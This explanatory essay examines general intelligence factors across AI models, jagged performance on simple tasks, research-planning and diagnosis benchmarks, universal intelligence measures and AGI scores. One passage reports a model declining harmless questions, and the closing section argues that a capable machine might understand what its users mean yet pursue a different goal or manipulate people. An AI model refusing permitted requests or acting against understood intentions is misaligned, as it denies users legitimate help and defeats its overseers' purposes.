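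Krakauer's paper also attributes 28 positive correlations to a set of six benchmarks, but six benchmarks form only 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15 pairs. The 28 pairs come from a set of eight benchmarks, in which the lowest correlation is 0.42. In the set of six, the lowest is 0.04, between programming and a harder test of general knowledge. All the correlations in both sets are positive, as the paper reports, but the 0.04 is practically zero. If it was calculated from only five models, the minimum Krakauer accepted, the true correlation could be almost anything.

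The "fall" in the paper's title is also uncertain. On four of the benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent among seven released over the next six months, and 64 per cent among four released after that. Krakauer suggests that models began to specialise when developers trained some of them to reason at length before answering. This is plausible but, as the paper acknowledges, four models are too few to show it.

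Krakauer also reports that most benchmarks correlate negatively once the first component has been removed, and sees this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But removing the first component from five tests that all correlate equally leaves correlations of −0.25 even if no model has specialised, so the average Krakauer found, −0.24, is not evidence of specialisation. The better evidence is that two pairs remained positively correlated: competition mathematics with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

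### Size, release date and shared training

A general factor across models could simply reflect differences in scale. Language models improve predictably as developers add data, computation and parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. If scale correlates 0.9 with scores on each of two benchmarks, and nothing else connects them, the benchmarks will correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

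Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that ordinary factor analysis confuses a language model's size with its abilities. Kearns fitted several statistical models to results from a large public leaderboard. In the one Kearns proposes, size influences a language model's abilities, which in turn influence its scores, with an allowance for measurement error. It fitted better than the ordinary factor model, and the dominant factor disappeared, apparently because that factor had reflected size.

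Size is still a common cause of sorts, like the good upbringing in Shalizi's example, which raises several separate abilities without being an ability itself. The distinction matters when a developer changes a model without making it bigger. Extra training in mathematics alone might improve a model's mathematics and leave its other scores unchanged. The earlier correlations would then be a poor guide to the new model.

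Release date has a similar effect, since newer models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer estimated how fast scores on each benchmark had risen over time, then looked only at whether each model did better or worse than expected for its date. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations stayed positive, so the general factor does not simply reflect progress over time. The adjustment did not remove the effect of size, which can differ greatly between models released in the same month.

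Models also learn from much the same internet text, and their developers try to do well on the same well-known benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac preferred to describe their factor as a measure of achievement rather than intelligence. They compared it to crystallised ability and found little evidence of fluid ability, which people use to solve unfamiliar problems.

### Why a strong factor allows uneven abilities

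A model can be much worse at one benchmark than another even when scores on the two are perfectly correlated across models. Suppose that three successive models score 60, 80 and 95 per cent on graduate-level science, and 10, 30 and 45 per cent on reading clock faces. The correlation is exactly 1, but every model scores 50 points lower on clocks than on science, and the newest still misreads more than half of the clock faces, which a child who can tell the time could read.

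Correlations do not show this gap because they compare each model with the average model on the same benchmark. The 45 per cent on clocks counts as an excellent score because the other two models did worse. A general factor is therefore useful for choosing between models, since a model that is better at science will probably be better at clocks too, but it does not measure whether the chosen model is reliable enough to use for reading clocks.

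People's abilities are uneven too, but this causes less trouble. Nearly every adult who can do graduate-level science can also read a clock, so an employer can safely assume the easier skill. No one has grounds to assume the same of a language model, which did not learn easy skills before hard ones.

### Simple prompts and two ways of scoring them

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple tasks. Its title plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, wrote prompts that people should find easy and that at least one model in a panel of leading models got wrong at least once. They then wrote variants of each prompt, changing details such as names or layout but keeping the logic. The final set has 544 prompts in 136 families of four.

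One prompt includes a picture of a neon sign, and the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. A person can count to the third letter of each word and note its colour. Each step is trivial, but all five colours have to be right. A model that identified each letter's colour correctly 99 per cent of the time would get the answer wrong about one time in twenty.

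Kelly and colleagues gave each model six tries at every prompt. The usual score is single-try accuracy, the share of tries that were correct. They also calculated a strict score, the chance that four tries at each of the four prompts in a family would all be correct. That means 16 correct answers in a row. For one prompt, the chance that four tries are all correct is:

chance = ways to choose four correct tries ÷ ways to choose any four of the six

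There are 15 ways to choose four tries out of six. If five of the six were correct, 5 of those 15 choices contain no mistake.

| Correct tries out of six | Single-try accuracy | Chance that four tries are all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 0% |

Kelly and colleagues calculated a family's strict score by multiplying the chances for its four prompts. Suppose a model answered three versions of the neon-sign prompt correctly every time and the fourth version five times out of six. Its single-try accuracy is 23 out of 24, or 96 per cent, but its strict score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.33, or 33 per cent.

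The five models with the highest strict scores answered correctly on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries, but their strict scores averaged 85.8 per cent. The table shows some of the 18 models, and its last two columns give strict scores for two kinds of task.

| Model | Single-try accuracy | Strict score | Mathematics and rule-following | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
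| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

Small differences in single-try accuracy become large ones under the strict rule. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on single tries and by 29 on the strict score. About 4 points of that gap come from Opus declining to answer harmless questions, which counted as failures.

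### Inconsistency or inability?

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks but mostly fail to use it consistently. Their evidence is that these models solved practically every family at least once. But this is a very lenient test of ability, because one correct answer in 16 tries, on any of the four versions, is enough to pass.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a 97.9 per cent chance of solving a single prompt at least once in four tries and a 97.5 per cent chance of solving it all four times. These figures are so close that nearly all its errors must come from about 11 of the 544 prompts, which it got wrong almost every time. If its errors had been scattered at random over all the prompts, its strict score would have been about 70 per cent, not 92.4. Weaker models are much less consistent. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the same two figures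 are 83.6 and 52.6 per cent.

Repeating a question is therefore a good way to catch a weak model's mistakes, but it works poorly for the best one. Someone who gives GPT-6.2 Astra one of those 11 prompts will usually get a wrong answer, and another if they ask again.

Changing the question slightly helps more. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models failed that version in 78 of 108 tries, but failed the other three versions in only 11 of 324 tries combined. An examiner who used only one of those three would have concluded that the models could do the task. Across the better models, failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing others in the same family, so performance is uneven even on tasks that a person would see as almost identical.

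### How well do people do?

Four people tried the original prompt in each family without calculators, web searches or other tools. On the prompts in the final benchmark, they were right 90.8 per cent of the time and typically took about a minute. Twelve of the 18 models had higher single-try accuracy than the four people.

The comparison is rough. The models' figures cover all four versions of each prompt, whereas people saw only one. The 90.8 per cent figure also slightly overstates people's accuracy, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least three of the four people had solved. On the larger set of candidate prompts, people were right 80.3 per cent of the time.

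Nobody measured how people would score under the strict rule. If each person had a 90.8 per cent chance of answering correctly on every try, independently of their other tries, they would get 16 in a row right only 21 per cent of the time. This estimate is surely too pessimistic, since someone who has understood a question usually gets it right again. But people do make mistakes, so a strict score of 85.8 per cent looks alarming mainly when compared with perfect human performance.

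The prompts also exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose them after a model had failed on them. The results show that simple failures still exist and where to find them, but not how often someone using AI to plan a holiday will encounter one.

People and models differ most clearly in which tasks they get wrong. People were least accurate on mathematics and rule-following and most accurate on pictures. The order was reversed for models, whose single-try accuracy fell from 98 per cent on mathematics and rule-following to 83 per cent on pictures. Across 19 narrower kinds of task, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on multi-step logical deduction, which models almost always solved. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest tasks for people.

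The two findings are compatible because this correlation is measured across tasks, whereas the general factor comes from correlations across models. A better model tends to be better at every kind of task, but how easy a task is for people poorly predicts how easy it is for any model.

### Explanations for jaggedness

The simplest explanation for many of these errors is poor perception. Kelly and colleagues used another language model to classify the wrong answers, and it classified about 73 per cent as involving a misread picture. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. Many answers were nearly right, such as a count that was off by one.

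More reasoning does little to fix visual errors. When Kelly and colleagues limited how much Gemini 4 Carbon could reason before answering, its strict score on mathematics and rule-following fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent, but its score on vision tasks fell only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent. If a model detects five mugs where there are four, any further reasoning starts from the wrong number.

Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar weakness in ten models, most of them from 2025, using tests adapted from ones psychologists give to people. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid any box already ruled out. The models received a record of all their earlier moves, so they did not have to remember anything. On the harder version, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 from pictures alone. Its score rose to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of the same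 scene, although the text contained no new information. Among the 11 people who took the test, performance did not differ significantly between pictures and text.

Some errors seem to come from the training data rather than from perception. In 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, overlooking a detail that changed the answer. For example, a model might explain how to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in several trips, even though the question says that the boat holds all three. The training text contains the familiar version many times but perhaps never the altered one. Chess masters rely on familiar patterns in a similar way.

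Training methods probably contribute as well. Developers now give models a great deal of practice on problems that a computer can mark, such as mathematics with a known answer or programs that must pass tests. A model can attempt millions of these and learn from every result, which helps to explain the fast progress in mathematics and programming. It is a weaker explanation for the mugs, because a computer can mark a count just as easily as a sum. Developers may have had less reason to train models to count mugs.

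"Easy" here means easy for people. Sighted people have practised seeing and counting objects since infancy and no longer notice that it takes skill. Language models are trained very differently, so there was never a strong reason to expect the same tasks to be easy for them.

### Are simple errors disappearing?

Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 study that popularised the phrase "jagged frontier", argued in November 2026 that the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors. Results from Humanity's First Exam largely support this for text tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score was 97 per cent on prompts without pictures, though the researchers had looked for prompts that models fail. On prompts with pictures it was 89 per cent, so simple visual errors have become rarer but still occur.

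The gap is also closing quickly. Anthropic's strict score rose from 49.7 per cent with Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7 per cent with Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's rose from 83.4 per cent with GPT-6 Astra to 92.4 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same company, although Google's Gemini 4 Neon beat the more powerful Gemini 4 Carbon. Models that are better at hard problems therefore tend to be better at simple ones, although the two abilities improve from different starting points.

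### Easy tasks are not the same as judgement

The prompts in Humanity's First Exam are simple because they have one right answer that most people can find in about a minute. Everyday judgement is often hard for everyone, and sensible people may disagree about the answer even afterwards. A model could therefore answer such prompts correctly and still give terrible advice about a pension.

The benchmark tests judgement only slightly. Of its 136 families, 18 test reasoning and language, and three of those concern implied meaning, such as recognising sarcasm. The three best models on these 18 families each had a strict score of 88.9 per cent, or 16 families. This is slightly lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's score on vision tasks, but the difference means little with so few families.

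Errors on easy tasks still matter for judgement when a decision depends on the results. If a model misreads one figure in a photographed loan agreement, careful reasoning about the loan will lead to the wrong conclusion. But these errors are comparatively easy to catch because the user can check the page, whereas bad advice about whether to take out the loan may go unnoticed for years.

### Choosing experiments

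Some of the best evidence that AI judgement is improving comes from tests of scientific research skills. A scientist with a limited budget has to decide which experiment to run next and what to conclude from the last one, with no textbook to consult. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing what data to train a model on.

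The model being tested only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI system, the same in every run, wrote the programs and carried out the experiments, so a model could not gain an advantage by being a better programmer. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same system under the same limits, including 40 hours on a powerful chip. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. For each problem, Jaffe and Sherburn used the best expert attempt as the standard.

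The study measured efficiency by how much computing time each participant needed to reach a given result. The leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 hours to match what took one of them 40. Each attempt also cost about a thirtieth as much.

Opus 5.5 is the same model that had a strict score of 51.5 per cent on simple vision tasks. Its abilities were very uneven, since it could outdo specialists at planning research but could not count objects reliably. The finding is also evidence against the idea that models can only answer questions that resemble their training data, because Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the problems from scratch and kept them secret.

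However, while the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, their final scores, regardless of how much computing time they used, have doubled only about every 15 months and show no sign of speeding up. Efficiency can grow faster than scores because progress on a problem often slows down. If an expert's score rises by only 5 per cent in the last 20 of 40 hours, a model's score needs to be only 5 per cent higher than the expert's at 20 hours for the model to count as twice as efficient.

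The problems also gave prompt feedback, because the model saw the score for each submission before choosing its next step. In Hogarth's terms, this was a "kind" learning environment. Jaffe and Sherburn chose such problems on purpose and point out that the results may therefore overstate progress. Their definition of research taste also includes choosing which problems are worth solving, but their benchmark does not test this. That choice is the part of research taste most like everyday judgement, where people have to notice that there is a decision to make.

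### Diagnosing patients

Medicine is closer to ordinary life, and doctors have to decide what to ask before they have anything to interpret. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from a leading medical journal, the AI system reached the correct diagnosis 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians with access to reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 per cent for the AI system and 47 per cent for the physicians.

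The typical cases are more useful here because they test whether the AI system is jagged, excelling at rare diseases but stumbling over common ones. It did almost equally well on both. The physicians did better on the typical cases, which narrowed the AI system's lead from 47 points to 33. So a task that was easier for people was again not easier for the AI system.

Diagnosis requires some of what everyday judgement requires, because information arrives piece by piece and each test has a cost. But each case had a correct answer, and the AI system had been given the task of finding it. A real patient may hide how much they drink, or may care more about getting home to a sick child than about getting a diagnosis. The study is strong evidence about diagnosis but weaker evidence about deciding what the patient should do next.

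### Tasks without an answer key

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. This fits how developers train models, because a computer can mark a proof but cannot easily mark advice about whether to forgive a brother.

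The results on research and diagnosis are consistent with this view. Both tasks are much more open than a mathematics exam, since the model has to decide what to find out, but they are still verifiable because the researchers could check the outcome. The results show that verifiable tasks now cover much of what people used to call judgement, including some decisions with incomplete information.

It is harder to say how far behind AI is on open-ended tasks, because they have no answer key, which makes them difficult both to train for and to measure. Researchers can ask people to rate a model's advice, but people may prefer advice that is fluent or agrees with them. Part of the apparent gap could therefore be a difference in how well researchers can detect progress, and both improvements and failures in open-ended judgement might go unrecorded.

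If open-ended judgement correlates with benchmark scores across models, as most measured abilities do, newer models should give better advice than older ones. Their advice could still be worse than their mathematics, just as the imaginary models stayed 50 points worse at clocks. A direct test would have to follow real decisions for years, as studies of people's debts and accidents do, and developers would have replaced the models many times before the results were in.

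## Can minds be ranked on a single scale of intelligence?

Some pairs of minds are easy to rank by intelligence, but for most pairs someone first has to decide which abilities matter. Claude Opus 5.5 planned AI research more efficiently than the best human experts but could not count objects reliably, so whether it is more intelligent than those experts depends on how much weight each ability gets. Ranking an octopus, a surgeon and a language model requires the same kind of decision, although people often talk as if all three had a place on one scale.

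### Dominance and weights

If ability is a list of scores, one mind clearly ranks above another, or "dominates" it, when it scores at least as high on everything and higher on something. When each mind is better than the other at something, neither dominates, and the ranking depends on the weight given to each ability.

| | Mathematics | Memory | Understanding people | Total, equal weights | Total, half the weight on understanding people |
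|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind A | 90 | 70 | 35 | 65 | 57.5 |
| Mind B | 60 | 50 | 70 | 60 | 62.5 |

Mind A scores 5 points higher overall if the three abilities count equally, but Mind B scores 5 points higher if understanding people counts for half and the other two for a quarter each. A third mind with scores of 95, 75 and 75 would score higher than both whatever the weights.

The more abilities we compare, the less likely it is that one person is better than another at all of them. If ten abilities were unrelated, the chance that one of two randomly chosen people would be better at all ten is 2 × (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. If every pair of abilities correlates 0.5, the chance rises to 18 per cent. Positive correlations between abilities therefore make people much easier to rank, but even in the second case, more than four in five pairs of people can't be ranked until someone decides how much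 weight to give each ability.

### Why g works for people

Factor analysis supplies weights for a human population by giving the most weight to the tests that correlate best with the others, so nobody has to decide whether vocabulary matters more than picture recognition. The exact weights also matter less when abilities correlate. Suppose ten tests all correlate 0.5, and one psychologist counts only the first five while another counts only the last five. Their rankings of people would still correlate 0.83, compared with zero if the tests were uncorrelated.

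These weights describe how people differ. Nearly every adult can recognise a friend's face, so this skill hardly varies and contributes almost nothing to *g*. A machine without this nearly universal human skill would therefore lose almost nothing on a scale built from *g*.

The correlations may also not hold outside our species. A person who can multiply eight-digit numbers in their head is probably good at other kinds of reasoning, but a pocket calculator is not. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, accept that IQ tests may measure something broader in people, but deny that the same score would mean the same thing in a machine. Researchers have found a general factor across AI models too, but its weights describe how those models differ, and they need not match the human weights.

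Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that any formula for combining abilities across different kinds of mind is arbitrary, because an equally plausible formula would give a very different result. They are right if the question is simply which mind is more intelligent. But a hospital choosing between a physician and an AI system can justify giving some abilities more weight than others, because it knows what the job requires. The resulting ranking applies only to that job.

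### Gould and the ladder

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known attack on ranking people by intelligence in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused intelligence researchers of two fallacies. The first, reification, is treating an abstract concept as a thing, as when someone finds a general factor and concludes that general intelligence is an object in the head. The second is arranging complicated variation on a single ascending scale.

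Treating *g* as proof of a single brain property is reification, but *g* can still be a useful summary, like an economic index. The second fallacy, ranking, is more serious here because a ranking can hide that its order depends on how much weight each ability gets.

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly extends the objection to animals and machines. He compares the scale of intelligence to the old idea of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. Every living species has been evolving for equally long, and biologists now draw them as the tips of a branching tree. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence either. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at most other things. Kelly concludes that the phrase "smarter than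 humans" is meaningless.

Even if intelligence has many dimensions, one mind can be smarter than another. In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post for the Princeton research centre CITP, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives an example from baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, hit accurately and hit with power. These are separate skills, but every professional centre fielder is better than Felten at all of them, and therefore better at the position. Likewise, a machine that beat people at every mental task would be smarter than people.

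Kelly also argues that no such machine will exist, because engineers always face trade-offs and a device that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialised one. This is a reasonable rule for devices of the same size and cost. But a general machine can surpass people without beating the best specialised machines. It can also use specialised tools, as a language model does when it runs a calculator program. Kelly's argument is therefore a reason to expect machines to be better at some tasks than others, but a weak reason to think that people will always be better at something.

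### LeCun and Hassabis

People often treat human intelligence as the model for general intelligence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun rejected this in December 2025, saying that people are highly specialised and that their apparent generality is "simply an illusion", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, argue that people think of themselves as general because they do not notice the tasks they cannot do. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as seeing and moving. These tasks feel easier than chess but are harder for computers. The paper's example is Magnus Carlsen, possibly the greatest chess player ever, who is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary chess programs play far better.

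Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he argues that the human brain is roughly a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, so it could in theory learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. He also finds it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess at all.

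Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is true. With only 20 yes-or-no facts to consider, the number of possible rules for reaching a yes-or-no answer has more than 315,000 digits. But nearly all of these rules are patternless lists of answers that a mind could learn only by memorising, so failing to learn them is hardly a sign of specialisation.

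Hassabis's definition cannot rank minds. By that definition, a slow home computer from the 1980s would be as general as a brain, because it could also run any learning program if it had unlimited time and memory. Minds differ in what they can do with limited time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore propose measuring how quickly a system learns new tasks. This is more useful, but it does not produce a single scale by itself. People learn new faces quickly and long strings of digits slowly, so their learning speeds on different tasks would still have to be weighted and combined.

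### A universal measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define a scale that would apply to any possible mind. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that an agent (a person, animal or program) can act on and that responds with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. The measure adds up the agent's success in every environment that a computer could simulate:

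universal intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The environment's weight is 2^(−K), which halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth.

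Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight in their measure of intelligence because they think intelligent agents should prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an IQ test.

The measure gives sensible results in some easy cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it could only play chess. A very basic program that records which actions brought rewards and repeats them would score higher, since it would have some success in many environments.

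However, the weights still depend on the choice of programming language, or in Legg and Hutter's terms the reference machine that runs the programs, because that choice affects program length. Changing the machine changes all program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which matters little for some purposes, but a change of 10 bits can multiply an environment's weight by 1,024.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice of reference machine can largely determine an agent's score. In one example, the reference machine gives 99.9 per cent of the weight to a single environment, in which the agent's first action earns it either full reward forever or nothing forever. An agent that happens to choose the right action scores above 0.999, and one that chooses the wrong action scores below 0.001, no matter how well either would do in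 other environments. Using a similar construction, they proved that a reference machine can be chosen to put an agent that does nothing arbitrarily close to the top of the scale.

Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, and nobody would choose one in practice, but it is hard to define what makes a machine natural. One attempt to do so, based on how easily machines can simulate one another, failed. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions Legg and Hutter's suggestion of using the machine with the fewest internal states. This would settle which machine to use, but only by adopting another convention.

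Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. Any two agents that behave differently will choose different actions after some history. One can then design an environment that produces this history, rewards the first agent's choice forever and gives the second agent nothing. One agent can therefore dominate another only over a limited range of tasks, which someone has to choose. For example, a professional can be better than Felten at everything in baseball only because baseball excludes games designed to reward Felten's mistakes.

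Even with an agreed reference machine, the measure would be hard to use. No program can calculate K for every environment, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition unsuitable for testing real agents directly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that the score depends almost entirely on environments that take 100 bits or fewer to describe, although almost all environments take more. Skill at a task as complex as running a hospital would therefore barely affect the score.

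### From a mouse to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, uses a less formal scale. In a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*, he draws a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end and a long empty stretch to the right. He places the two humans almost together because their brains have nearly the same design, whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). If this is right, AI could pass from below the least able person to above the most able one very quickly.

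The order on this line is hard to dispute, but the distances are easier to dispute. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) uses an imaginary IQ scale with rats at 10, chimpanzees at 30, the village idiot at 60 and Einstein at 200, and warns that real IQ does not work this way. The order is the same as Yudkowsky's, but the gap between the two humans is more than four times the gap between the chimpanzee and the village idiot. Both scales are illustrations, and no measurement shows which spacing is correct.

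Similar brain designs can also produce very different performance. Fix (2021), in *Why ‘General Intelligence’ Doesn’t Exist*, compares two chess players who lost to computers. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus lost in 1967 to a program that examined about 16,000 positions per second. Garry Kasparov lost in 1997 to Deep Blue, which examined 200 million per second, or 12,500 times as many. Computers took 30 years to go from beating an amateur to beating the world champion. Positions per second are a crude measure, since programs also got better at choosing which positions to examine, but the human range in chess was certainly not tiny.

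Because scores on mental tests correlate, averaging over many tasks would not erase the differences between people. Fix thinks these differences would nearly vanish, because nobody is best at everything. If tasks were unrelated, average scores on 100 of them would vary only a tenth as much as scores on one. With an average correlation of 0.29, as in Carroll's data, the averages would still vary more than half as much.

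AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the human range is substantial compared with the space below it, but accepts that there is no good overall measure for comparing species. Yudkowsky's line is a useful reminder that Einstein need not be near the upper limit of possible intelligence, but it is poor evidence about how long AI takes to cross the human range, which depends on the task.

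Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This is almost the same as outperforming humans on every task in a limited range, and it does not require a single scale of intelligence. A reader can therefore reject a single scale from mouse to Einstein and still think that superintelligence is possible.

### A score for artificial general intelligence

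*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns the broad abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll scheme into a score for machines. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. The score has ten parts, each worth 10 per cent, and a system that reaches 100 per cent counts as AGI. The table gives the results for two OpenAI models.

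| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

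GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on every ability, so no choice of weights could reverse their order. But the weights greatly affect the size of the gap. If only reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning counted, GPT-4 would score 33 per cent and GPT-5 would score 90. If only general knowledge, the two kinds of long-term memory and speed counted, they would score 38 and 40 per cent. So GPT-5's total of 57 per cent does not mean that AI had come 57 per cent of the way to human ability.

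Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system gets 9 points for scoring 90 per cent on speed even if it cannot retain anything new, and doubts that such a system could count as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the simple average. The choice of average greatly affects the results. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give both models zero because neither could store long-term memories, and so would show none of the progress between them.

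The score also has a ceiling. A system gets at most 10 points for mathematics, which covers subjects from arithmetic to calculus. GPT-5 already scored 10, so a later system that could prove famous conjectures would earn no extra points for it. A ceiling makes sense for testing whether AI has matched an educated adult, but the score can't rank systems that exceed people in some areas and fall short in others.

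Other researchers have used the same theory of human abilities to build a very different score. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skills because they wanted to measure only minds. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half of the total to a single category for sensing and movement, and divides the other half among cognitive abilities. A language model with full marks on the cognitive half and none on the other would score 50 per cent. A robot with half marks for cognition and full marks for sensing and movement would score 75 per cent. On the cognitive half alone, the language model would score 100 per cent and the robot 50 per cent.

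OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-5, so GPT-5's score of 57 per cent describes AI in 2025. However, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses scores from Hendrycks and colleagues for its frontier model.

### Would a brilliant machine know what people mean?

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker makes an argument about AI that resembles inferring good sense from brilliance. People who worry about AI describe a machine that floods a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam. Pinker finds this incoherent. He argues that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence, so a machine clever enough to rewire brains or turn one element into another would not misunderstand its instructions so stupidly.

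The usual reply is that understanding an intention is different from adopting it. Bostrom had already argued in 2014 that a machine might fully understand what its programmers meant and still pursue the goal they gave it. People can also understand an intention without adopting it. A swindler understands what a pensioner hopes to get from an investment and uses that knowledge to steal the money. A tax adviser may know what a law was for while helping a client avoid it.

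Pinker accepts a similar distinction elsewhere in the book, where he argues that intelligence does not bring a desire for power. LeCun likewise says that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are different things. They are probably right, but by the same reasoning, intelligence does not make a machine want to do what people mean either. The machine's goals have to come from somewhere else, such as its training.

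Pinker's claim about understanding also assumes that very different abilities go together. This is a reasonable assumption about people, since anyone who can design a reactor has also grown up talking to other people. But a machine can lack that background. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without being able to understand language, and a program that designed new materials might be just as unable to understand what its users wanted.

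Language models fit Pinker's view better, because they usually understand ordinary requests well. But this ability comes from training on human writing and instructions, so it is not evidence that any machine capable of great feats would understand such requests too.

The assumption is most plausible for feats that involve people, such as persuading a government to change a law. A machine could hardly do that without understanding what people mean. But that understanding would also be least reassuring here, because a machine with a different goal could use it to manipulate people.

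A machine could have all the engineering skill it needs to flood the town below the dam and still misunderstand its instructions. Pinker could say that such a machine is not truly intelligent, but that would make his claim true by definition, and the town would still be at risk.

Developers can test whether a system understands a request separately from whether it acts on that understanding. They can give a system a badly worded instruction, ask it what the user probably wanted, and then see what it does. A correct answer followed by the wrong action would show that the system understood the request but did not do what the user wanted.
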